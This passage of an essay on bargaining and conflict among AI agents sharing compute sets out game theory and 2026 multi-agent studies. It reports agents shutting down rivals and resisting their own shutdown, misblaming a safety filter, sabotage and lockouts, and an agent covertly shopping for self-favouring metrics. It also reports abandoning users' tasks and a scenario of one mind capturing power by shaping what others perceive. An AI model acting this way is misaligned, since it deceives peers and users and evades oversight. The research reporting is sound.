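So far the agents have told each other everything they know, but agents with different goals have reasons not to. Suppose the cluster divides its 90 hours in proportion to what each agent says it needs. If all three truthfully say 60, each gets 30. If the studio's agent says 120 instead, it gets 45 and the others get 22.5 each. If all three say 120, each gets 30 again, and no one can tell from the reports how long the jobs really take.

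Shared logs would expose that lie, because the other agents could check how long similar jobs had taken. Facts that come from one agent's own instructions are harder to check. If the studio tells its agent that the film can wait until Monday, the agent can leave this out when it asks for hours tonight. The others may draw conclusions from its silence, but only if they know that there was a deadline to report. Aumann's two people reach common knowledge by telling each other their estimates and trusting what they hear. Rivals have less reason to trust each other, and the political scientist James Fearon counted the incentive to misrepresent private information among the causes of war.

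Team members who share a goal don't always report honestly. Blanes i Vidal and Möller, in *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams*, model people who choose a project together and then each put in their own effort. A member who learns that the favoured project is the worse one may keep quiet to avoid discouraging the others. The team can then choose that project even though every member privately knows of a better one. These members have to be motivated to work, unlike the members of a team in Radner's sense. AI agents that work equally hard on any project would not have this reason to keep quiet.

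Agents that share all their knowledge still can't read all of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that models in 2025 could consider roughly 200,000 to one million tokens at once, or up to a couple of thousand pages. A busy cluster's logs can easily be longer than that, so someone has to write summaries, decide which notes a search returns first, and delete old entries. Only a limited number of facts can go at the top of a summary.

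Whoever keeps the summary therefore has some power over the other agents. If the studio's agent keeps it, it might record that the laboratory left 20 hours unused last week and omit the power failure that caused this. All three agents would then share the same information, but that information would favour the studio. The others could check the summary if the full logs stayed open, but checking takes compute, and they would need a reason to suspect an omission. They could instead appoint a neutral curator, provided they could agree on one.

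A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, is about how one mind could capture power in a society of equally brilliant AI minds, none of them wicked. Its author says the AI model Claude drafted it. In the post's scenario, one mind gains a small lead in compute, uses it to gain more, and shapes what the others perceive so that they don't object. The argument assumes separate interests from the start, since each mind wants to keep existing and improving. Its more useful point is that transparency lets the others notice a problem but does not stop it.

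### Kavka's angels

Disputes can arise without deceit. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) argues that Madison was wrong. Kavka defines a government as a part of society that claims the sole right to use force and has enough power to enforce that claim.

Kavka's angels always act in good conscience, but they don't know everything and can honestly disagree about what justice requires. Many will compromise. Others, whom Kavka calls uncompromisers, will settle a dispute only on their own terms because they put some other principle above agreement. Kavka then assumes that successful dispositions will spread, as angels copy what works or newcomers learn from those who did well.

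Suppose pairs of angels dispute 60 GPU-hours at a time. Two compromisers take 30 each. An uncompromiser who meets a compromiser takes all 60, and two uncompromisers deadlock and get nothing. If 90% of the angels are compromisers, a compromiser averages 27 hours per dispute and an uncompromiser averages 54. Uncompromisers therefore multiply until almost every dispute ends in deadlock. A government can break the deadlock by imposing a settlement, and each side can accept the terms knowing that the other must keep to them too.

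The decline need not be complete. If a deadlock also took 20 hours from each side, uncompromisers would lose their advantage once they made up 60% of the population. Both kinds would then persist, though many disputes would still end in deadlock.

Shared knowledge affects the premises of this argument differently.

| Premise | Effect of shared knowledge |
|---|---|
| Angels make honest mistakes about facts. | Defeats it, provided that they trust each other's reports. |
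| They can't tell whether others are keeping to a settlement. | Largely defeats it, since a common log shows breaches, though only after they happen. |
| They weigh moral principles differently. | Leaves it standing. |
| Some put a principle above compromise. | Leaves it standing, although the others now know who they are. |
| Successful dispositions spread. | Leaves it standing, and may speed up the spread, since everyone can see what works. |

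Knowing who the uncompromisers are could help a good deal. Kavka also considers avengers, who compromise with others but hold a grudge against anyone who has refused to. With a common log, an avenger can recognise an uncompromiser before their first dispute and refuse to deal with it. That works if there are other partners, but three agents on one cluster cannot avoid each other.

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, reply that truly good people would not refuse to compromise, or would stop refusing once they saw the result. They could take their disputes to a private arbitrator, as baseball players and their teams do over salaries. If some did refuse all compromise, creating a state would only shift their fight to who controls it. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, adds that angels would normally recognise each other as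 angels, and so would know enough to settle honest disagreements without force.

Kavka anticipated the appeal to arbitration. Angels who rank another value above keeping promises will either not promise to accept the arbitrator's decision or break the promise when too much is at stake. If someone enforces the decision against them, Kavka says, that amounts to a government.

Brennan and Freiman make the stronger argument about perfectly good people, since someone who refuses every fair procedure doesn't seem perfectly good. Their objection is weaker when applied to AI agents, because an agent may refuse on its principal's instructions. A developer could train agents to accept arbitration, but a principal who expected to lose would have reason to prefer an agent without that training.

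The dispute is also about force, but an arbitrator's award can be binding without force, and so political. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz similarly separated law from force. Lukina (2026) explains in *Angels, Demons, Us* that Raz imagined a society of angels who obey without threats but may disagree about values and policies. They would still need a legislature to choose common rules and courts to interpret them.

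Lukina compares Raz's angels with those of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who all direct their actions towards God. Aquinas's higher angels guide the lower ones because they understand more. If all angels understood equally well, that reason for authority would disappear, but Raz's angels would still need to reconcile their different values.

### Whether ideal reasoners would share values

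Raz's angels would have much less to settle if full information also made their values converge. Many moral disputes depend on facts. Two people who argue about a drug law may both want fewer deaths and differ only about whether the law prevents them. Some philosophers explain much of moral disagreement this way and expect it to shrink as people learn more. On Peter Levine's blog, *how much of a constraint is conscience?* states the strongest version of this view, that if each situation has a right choice, people of ideal conscience would know it and act on it.

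*An Alternative to Relativism* calls a disagreement deep if it would persist between fully informed people who reasoned without error. The paper takes the extent and persistence of actual moral disagreement as evidence that some of it is deep, and gives the death penalty as a possible example.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) also reject the assumption that disagreement would end if everyone saw clearly enough. They trace much of it to divergent interests, values rooted in different ways of life, and people's different positions in society. They see progress as more like sewing a quilt than discovering a truth that was there all along. People with different outlooks keep inventing and repairing arrangements that let them live together and cooperate on practical goals.

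History can't show which of these views is right. People have disagreed for thousands of years, but they have never been fully informed or free of bias, so those who expect convergence can blame the disagreement on ignorance or bias. Agreement among AI agents wouldn't show which view is right either. A thousand copies of one model may give the same answer about the death penalty because they had the same training, and a model with different training might give another.

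Even if the agents shared the same values, their goals could still be opposed. Two lawyers may accept every principle of legal ethics and still face each other in court, because those principles require each of them to serve their own client. The agents on the cluster likewise serve different clients, namely the bank, the laboratory and the studio.

If all three agents acted on an ethics that ranked outcomes impartially, the dispute would end. The studio's agent might give its hours to the laboratory because it judged that a new medicine matters more than a film sequence. But the studio could then replace it with an agent that asks for the hours back.

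## Bargaining and conflict between agents that know all the facts

Suppose two agents send jobs to the same server every night, and each can either hold back or flood the queue. If both hold back, each finishes 6 jobs. If only one floods, it finishes 8 and the other finishes 2. If both flood, the server wastes much of the night switching between jobs, and each agent finishes 3. The queue is a commons, a resource that all members can use and that overuse depletes or jams. Both agents know all these numbers, and each wants only to finish as many of its own jobs as possible.

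On a single night, each agent does better by flooding, whatever the other does. Flooding raises its total from 6 jobs to 8 if the other holds back, and from 2 to 3 if the other floods. Flooding therefore dominates holding back, and the game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents flood and finish 3 jobs each, when they could have finished 6 each by both holding back. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. Neither agent has made a mistake, so more information would not help them.

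Meeting every night can help. Suppose each agent holds back until the other floods, and from then on floods every night. Whether this works depends on the agents' discount factor, δ, which is the value they place on a job finished tomorrow relative to one finished tonight. A patient agent has a δ close to 1. An agent that expects someone to shut it down soon has a low one. Holding back forever is worth 6/(1 − δ). Flooding tonight yields 8 jobs now and 3 on every later night, which is worth 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

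6 ≥ 8(1 − δ) + 3δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.4. An agent with only a 30% chance of running again tomorrow would flood. So would two agents that both knew which night was their last. They would flood on that night because no punishment could follow, so they would have no reason to hold back on the night before, and so on back to the first.

A shared log makes this kind of restraint easier by exposing any breach. But patient agents can also sustain less equal arrangements. Agent A might flood every fourth night while agent B always holds back. A would average 6.5 jobs a night and B 5. B would rather have 6, but 5 is better than the 3 it would get if the arrangement broke down. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the existence of cooperative equilibria in a repeated game does not explain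 how the players settle on one.

### Three ways to divide 90 hours

In the job queue, equal restraint is an obvious choice because it treats both agents alike and finishes the most jobs. Often no choice is this obvious. Suppose agent A finishes 1 task per GPU-hour, agent B finishes 2, and they have 90 GPU-hours to divide. If A gets x hours, A finishes x tasks and B finishes 2(90 − x). Three well-known rules for dividing the hours give different answers.

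| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | Tasks A finishes | Tasks B finishes | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total output | 0 | 90 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Nash's bargaining solution | 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Equal output | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

All three rules are impartial, because none depends on which agent has which name. B can argue for the first by pointing out that the group completes one fewer task for every hour A uses, and A can argue for the last by saying that a slower worker should not have to finish with less. They agree on every number in the table but still want different divisions.

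John Nash's 1950 solution is the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. If failure leaves both with nothing, the product is x × 2(90 − x), which is highest when x is 45. B's speed multiplies every possible product by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the answer. Nash's rule therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how much one of A's tasks is worth compared with one of B's. The other two rules require that comparison, and the agents may disagree about it as well. If A simulates medicines and B resizes photographs, for example, counting their tasks equally favours B.

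But Nash's rule depends on what happens if the talks fail. If B could finish 60 tasks on another machine, the rule would maximise x × (2(90 − x) − 60), and A would get only 30 hours. B receives more because it needs the agreement less. Rawls's complaint about dividing things by threat advantage applies here too, so A could accept the arithmetic and still reject the rule.

### When agents follow different ideas of fairness

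*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term normative disagreement for differences over which principle should select among mutually beneficial outcomes. In its simplest example, two players choose between two options and get nothing unless their choices match. The first option pays them 4 and 1, and the second pays 2 each. The first has the greater total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin that both can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the highest product of the two payoffs.

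Impartial principles can still rule out some outcomes. If one option gave the two players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, the second player would do slightly better under the second option, but no impartial principle would favour it. If the options were symmetric, such as 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, tossing a fair coin would satisfy every impartial principle. The hard cases are those where the players' positions differ, as A's and B's do because of their speeds.

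Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents to play repeated games, then paired agents that had learned separately. These pairs usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the bargaining games, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse.

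In one of the games, a player with a different idea of fairness can appear to be cheating. Two players move around a grid with two kinds of coin. They must collect the first kind together, and doing so benefits one player more than the other. The second kind is coloured, and each player can collect coins of its own colour alone. A player that cares about equality may sometimes take a coin alone to even out the gains. Some of the trained agents treated such moves as a breach of cooperation and punished them.

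Each agent had full information about the other's rewards, so ignorance of them was not the cause. But the agents were small and could not discuss their principles. Language models might do better by talking, though they might also become skilled at arguing for whichever principle favoured their own side.

Stastny and colleagues also gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again from its own list. In the two-option game, cooperation then failed only when the two lists had nothing in common. But when one agent would accept either principle and its partner would accept only one, the flexible agent ended up following its partner's principle. A principal who expects others to send flexible agents therefore has a reason to send a stubborn one. Kavka's uncompromising angels gained over their neighbours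 in the same way.

### Fearon's three explanations of war

Disagreement about how to divide something does not by itself explain why anyone would fight over it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts by observing that war is costly, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two parties can divide $100 if they agree, or can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

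Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, A would win a fight for it with probability p, and fighting would cost them c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range and considers three reasons rational parties might fail to agree on a point within it: private information, an inability to make commitments, and stakes that the parties can't divide.

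Private information can hide the range of deals that both parties would prefer to fighting. If both are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should have the same estimate of who would win, a view that also lies behind Aumann's theorem. On this view, if their estimates differ, one side must know something the other doesn't. Each side has a reason to misrepresent its strength, so they can't settle the difference simply by telling each other what they know. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

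Shared knowledge removes this cause of conflict if it covers the agents' strengths and plans as well as the server logs. Agents that begin with secrets may also be able to reveal them safely. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that can disclose information conditionally, so that one might reveal a weakness only if the other has bound itself not to exploit it. This solution requires binding promises, which the parties in Fearon's next explanation cannot make.

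A commitment binds someone now to an action that they might later prefer not to take. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. In the $100 example, suppose whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $60, so a peaceful split would have to give each side at least $60, or $120 in all, which is more than the $100 available. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help here as it did in the job queue, because the loser of the first fight may not be around to retaliate. An agent that can revoke another's access to a cluster may have a similar first-strike advantage.

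A coming shift in power creates the same difficulty. Suppose A and B will share 90 GPU-hours tonight and another 90 tomorrow. Either can start a fight for control of the cluster on both nights. A fight would use up the equivalent of 10 hours for each of them. B has a 60% chance of winning tonight, but tomorrow A will receive administrator rights and would be certain to win. Fighting tonight is worth 0.6 × 180 − 10 = 98 hours to B and 0.4 × 180 − 10 = 62 hours to A, so both would prefer a deal that gives B 108 hours in total and A 72. But B can collect at most 90 hours tonight. The other 18 would have to come tomorrow, when A would have no reason to hand them over, so B fights tonight.

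Fearon sees this pattern in the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia's army would keep growing, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay as restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it was probably not enough to cause the war by itself.

A concession can also change the parties' future bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Similarly, an agent that gives up control of a cluster's scheduler in return for extra hours of computing time tonight may have nothing to bargain with tomorrow.

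Sharing knowledge does not solve these commitment problems. In Fearon's examples, the parties understand each other's motives perfectly and have no private information. B fights tonight because both agents correctly foresee how strong A will be tomorrow.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some disputes allow no compromise, such as which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this less convincing than the others, because the parties can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

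A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries that draw lots for a holy site. After the draw, the losing country has no more reason to give up the site than it had before, unless it has somehow committed itself to doing so. For this reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war. Two agents that toss a coin to choose a programming language face the same problem, because knowing exactly how much each language would save doesn't make the loser abide by the result.

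### Agents that can read each other's code

Software may be able to make commitments that people and governments can't. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the others before it acts. In one example, two programmers decide whether to open their private disk space for public use. Each would benefit if both opened their space, but would gain most by using the other's and keeping their own closed.

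In the job queue, Tennenholtz's solution is for each agent to submit a program that holds back if the other agent's program is identical to it and floods the queue otherwise. If both agents submit this program, each finishes 6 jobs. If one submits anything else, the other's program floods the queue, and the agent that switched finishes at most 3. Neither agent gains by changing its program alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. Unlike the threat to flood forever, this solution works even if the agents meet only once. The promise to hold back is binding because the same program checks the condition and acts on it.

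Exact comparison of program text is fragile. If one agent's program contains an extra space, two programs that behave identically will fail to recognise each other and flood the queue. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) study less fragile methods. The second paper examines programs that run their opponents' programs and respond to the resulting behaviour, so they treat opponents that act alike in the same way.

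Duclaux and colleagues describe another method, in which a program holds back only if it can find a proof, within a fixed length limit, that the other program will also hold back. If the limit is high enough, two copies of this program both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. A program that floods cannot exploit it, because no sound proof could show that a flooding program holds back.

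Practical results have been less impressive. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma and received each other's source code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are much better at reading programs than those entries were, but their own behaviour depends on their weights, which nobody can read like ordinary code. Copies of one model may have different instructions, so an exact comparison between them would fail unless it covered the right parts. An agent would also need evidence that the code it had received was the code the other agent was running.

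Partial access may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only a belief about what the other program is, perhaps from testing it or from knowing which family of models it belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread through a simulated population.

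### Too many possible agreements

Even perfect transparency doesn't determine which agreement the agents reach. Tennenholtz proved that any achievable outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the job queue, that minimum is 3 jobs. Suppose both agents submit a program under which A floods half the time at random and B always holds back, but both flood if the programs don't match. A would finish 7 jobs on average and B only 4, but B would finish at most 3 if it changed its program. Reversing the roles also gives an equilibrium, as does a pair of programs that always flood.

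Equal restraint is still the obvious choice in the queue, but the two agents with 90 GPU-hours have no obvious way to divide them. Suppose that if they fail to agree, both jam the cluster and each gets only 30 useful hours. Any division that gives each agent at least 30 hours can then be a program equilibrium. If A and B each submit a program that requires 60 hours for its own agent, the programs will not match, and the agents will lose a third of the cluster's capacity.

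Clifton calls such failures miscoordination and treats incompatible commitments as the central example. Better ways of making promises or disclosing information do not remove the problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to. Even a shared memory containing every fact about the cluster can't include a decision that another agent has not yet made. Stronger commitments also make it harder to recover when agents' commitments clash.

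The order in which agents commit matters a great deal. If A demands 60 hours through a published program that it can no longer change, B's best reply is to accept 30. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, and if both hurry, they may commit to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their first commitments clash. This would help, but they might disagree about the rules for that round too.

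### Merging into one agent

Two agents could avoid the need to trust each other by building a single successor to act for both. Clifton calls this a "value handshake", in which the successor's goal is to carry out the agents' treaty. Once the successor controls the cluster, neither original agent has to keep a promise about tomorrow's hours.

The economist John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 indicates what such a successor should aim for. As *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the result, if the principals have the same beliefs, the successor should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each principal. If the successor doesn't maximise any such sum, another policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Economists call a policy Pareto-optimal if no such improvement is possible.

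If the principals have different beliefs, the weights should not stay fixed. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it promises the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

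The robot settles this bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes nine to one in Alice's favour, and the robot gives Alice everything. Over a longer task, the weights keep shifting towards whoever predicts better. Bob would then have reason to regret the agreement, and Critch and Russell note that such a contract succeeds only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. Agents with a shared memory and the same prior would have no bets to make, so their weights would not change.

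With equal beliefs, the remaining question is what those weights should be. Return to A, which finishes 1 task per hour, and B, which finishes 2. If the weight on A's tasks is w and the weight on B's is 1 − w, the merged agent maximises

w × x + (1 − w) × 2(90 − x).

Each hour that moves from B to A adds w to this sum and takes away 2(1 − w). The merged agent therefore gives all 90 hours to A if w is above two-thirds and to B if w is below it. At exactly two-thirds, every division is equally good, so the weights don't determine how to divide the hours. Each agent can get 30 useful hours by refusing to merge, so one of them would reject any weight other than two-thirds. They could instead draw lots for all 90 hours, but they would then have to agree on the odds.

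A different measure of success makes compromise possible. Suppose each agent gains the same benefit from every doubling of its own output, so that its first few tasks matter most. The merged agent then gives A 90 × w hours, where w is A's weight. A weight of one-half produces Nash's equal division, and a weight of two-thirds gives A 60 hours. Any weight between one-third and two-thirds gives each agent at least the 30 hours it could get without merging. A will argue for two-thirds and B for one-third, so the agents still have to bargain over the weight.

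The merged agent has only one goal, so its later decisions about the cluster can be purely administrative. But its makers have to agree on the weights before it exists, and they may fail. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, warns that the harder it is to negotiate over a shared machine, the more likely the parties are to give up and build separate, competing machines.

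## What AI agents have done when they competed for shared resources

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. The card describes a conflict between agents that automated monitoring found in the company's own use of Mythos 5. The agents had mathematics problems to solve, but faulty software sometimes started several of them in one working directory, where they shared files, tools and a rate limit. Many shut down the agents they shared with and tried to keep those agents from shutting them down. Some mistakenly blamed a safety filter when other agents stopped their work.

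Nobody set out to provoke this fight, so it is better evidence than a staged one that agents can behave this way in ordinary work. But it is a single incident. Anthropic found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and fights between agents were rarer still. The agents' motives are also unclear. One agent might shut down another to gain its share of the rate limit, or only to stop it from interfering with shared files.

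### Three agents and one program

Two months later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described a test much more likely to produce conflict. In each run, three instances of one model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each model went through 120 four-hour runs.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. A run could end with one agent locking the others out, with all but one giving up, or with a truce in which all three agreed on a way to stop. Some runs never reached a settlement. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or were never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

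The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent locked the others out before letting them back in. Still, agents that made a truce had usually worked out that the others were following different instructions and meant no harm. They removed their sabotage, apologised in messages left with the code, and asked a human to step in. In the mathematics incident, the same model may have kept fighting partly because it blamed a safety filter and so saw no other agent to make a truce with.

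In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and to keep the winner. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the other two but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it described such a proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents for Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result, and gave up the task their users had set them.

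This contest was politics because it produced one binding decision for agents that had wanted different ones. The agents could measure the three versions objectively, but they first had to choose what to measure. Suppose the Rust version handles 900 requests a second, the Go version 700 and the TypeScript version 300, and that a routine change takes five hours in Rust, three in Go and two in TypeScript. Rust wins on speed and TypeScript on ease of change. Go wins if the goal is the easiest version to change that handles at least 500 requests a second.

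The losers kept to the agreement although nothing forced them to. Based on Clifton's argument about lotteries, one would expect less compliance. Their users might not have agreed, though, since a user who had asked for TypeScript got a Rust program and had no say in choosing the test.

A coin toss is harder to rig, but an agent that expects to win some other way has no reason to want one. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for different people, including data scientists who could not all get what they wanted. Messages mentioned a coin toss or drawing lots in 11 of 80 runs, but the agents tossed a coin in only two. More often, an agent refused because a toss gave it an even chance of the outcome it was trying to avoid. In one of the two runs with a toss, the losing agent accepted the result, as it had promised. In another run, the agents argued over which message was the first after a deadline,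 because their rule for the coin toss depended on it.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can also waste a shared resource without attacking one another. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automated requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. This behavior matches what the theory of the job queue predicts for a single night, when flooding benefits each agent whatever the others do. But the figures come from one run, and Anthropic gives no comparison with agents that held back, so it is unclear whether flooding reduced the number of accepted jobs, or by how much.

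Anthropic attributes much of the damage to how alike the agents were. Copies of a model in similar situations tend to do similar things, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If one agent in such a group starts sending more requests, the others are likely to do the same at about the same time.

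Sharing information can make this worse. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In a control test with an OpenAI model, the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. They finished 14 jobs in three rounds, although the servers could have processed all 16 in two. The jobs finished sooner when the researchers hid the request counts.

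In the main experiment, server A failed and then recovered, but the outdated shared status report still listed it as down. The agents knew that A might recover. With nine jobs left and one round to go, the researchers told some groups that A had just completed a job. Among agents running Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine then chose A in all 24 trials, so server B stood idle and only six jobs finished when eight could have. The news still reduced the share of deadlines the agents missed, from 29.7% to 18.8%.

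The server sat idle because the agents failed to coordinate, not because they were selfish. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of finishing its job there and is certain to finish at B. Going to B is therefore better for it and for the group, unless the others reason the same way and follow it. To split up, the agents needed some difference between them to act on. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, two of the models spread their requests more evenly and finished more jobs than when all the agents received the same number. A scheduler could also have solved the problem without any agent having to give up its goal.

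In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided in each round whether to request one unit from a system that could supply only one or two. They could not communicate. An agent gained a point for requesting when demand stayed within capacity or for not requesting when demand exceeded it, and otherwise lost a point. Over 43 runs, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Tossing coins weighted to match the capacity would have overloaded it in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31.25% with four agents and two units.

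However, the coin tosses were meant to prevent overload, while the agents were trying to win points. Suppose three agents compete for one unit and each requests it half the time. Requesting and staying away then each win a quarter of the time, so no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior, and the system is overloaded in half of all rounds. The smaller models did about as badly as self-interested agents tossing coins in this way would, so their result need not reflect poor reasoning. The larger models did much worse, although Mori and Johnson warn that other conditions also varied between the two sets of runs.

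Mori and Johnson describe the agents as forming aggressive, conservative and opportunistic "tribes". These are clusters that a program produced afterwards by sorting all 154 agents by how they had behaved. The agents did not know one another's identities and never joined a group. Most personality prompts had told the agents to be, for example, cautious, contrary or optimistic, so some of the clusters may simply reflect those prompts.

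In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven very small language models competed for a limited resource, and Johnson programmed them to form groups. Each model forecast demand from a list of recent totals, and a program turned the forecast into the probability that the agent would request the resource. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, overloads were lowest if each agent decided by an independent coin toss. When it could serve more than half, a mix of different models that adjusted their behaviour brought overloads close to zero.

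The seven agents usually split into two groups of three with one left over. At a capacity of two, this reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points compared with similar agents that formed no groups, because it prevented all seven from moving together. At a capacity of one, some group members won 84.2% of rounds while the system was overloaded in 91.5%. Johnson reports that these agents benefited from the collective failure, but most of their wins came from correctly staying away, which left them without the resource too, because an agent that makes a request can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload.

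### The same agents with more and less to share

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scarcity by changing only the supply in a simulation of a shared energy reserve. Each run had four copies of one model, from the GPT, Gemini or Grok family. Each copy managed one electricity user with its own generation and battery, and had instructions to keep that user's power on. The copies could not communicate, but they could see how full the reserve was and were told that heavy use could leave less for everyone later.

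Together the four users needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from the reserve in each round. At full health the reserve held up to 60 kWh, and with S kWh in store it renewed itself by

r × S × (1 − S/60)

kWh a round, where the researchers chose r. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full. It then supplies 13.75 kWh if r is 0.917, which is more than the users need, but only 9.17 kWh if r is 0.611. A reserve that shrinks also renews more slowly. With the lower r, renewal falls to about 6.9 kWh when 15 kWh are left, and it stops when the reserve is empty.

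With the larger supply, all three model families kept the reserve at least half full, but with the smallest they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. On average, it fell below half between the fifth and seventh of 24 rounds. The agents had used the reserve to keep the power on early, which left too little for later. The users then had to buy power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the runs.

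The four users could have avoided this by saving roughly 1.8 kWh a round between them, which would have matched the 9.17 kWh of renewal. That is less than half a kWh each out of a nightly demand of 10. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would have drained it about as badly as the models did. Self-interest alone was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, and the agents behaved as if they also gave too little weight to the future.

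The experiment cannot show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve renewed, or failed to coordinate. More time to reason reduced the average shortfall in Gemini's runs from 46% to 10% of the level at which the reserve renews fastest, so too little reasoning was part of Gemini's problem. More time did not help the GPT or Grok models.

Agents can still overuse a shared resource when they know how to calculate a sustainable amount. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested models on the calculations needed to manage a shared pool, then had them manage one where a single agent had more power than the rest. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, answered all 50 questions about sustainable use correctly, yet its groups exhausted the pool within a round or two. Across six models, how long the pool lasted depended closely on how much the powerful agent took and only weakly on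 reasoning test scores.

Selfishness can also come from users. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for games in which restraint helps the group. Half of the instructions used words such as "selfish", and half used words such as "altruistic". The models turned 9,216 strategies into programs, and the researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever kind of agent was earning more.

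In one of the games, each agent can keep a point or contribute it to a fund that doubles all contributions and shares them equally. A contributor gets back half of the point in a group of four, but only about three hundredths of it in a group of 64. Welfare efficiency measures everyone's combined total on a scale from 0% for the worst possible to 100% for the best. Across the three games, it ended up between 57% and 91% in groups of four and between 4% and 23% in groups of 64. In the larger groups, no more than 19% of users still had public-spirited agents.

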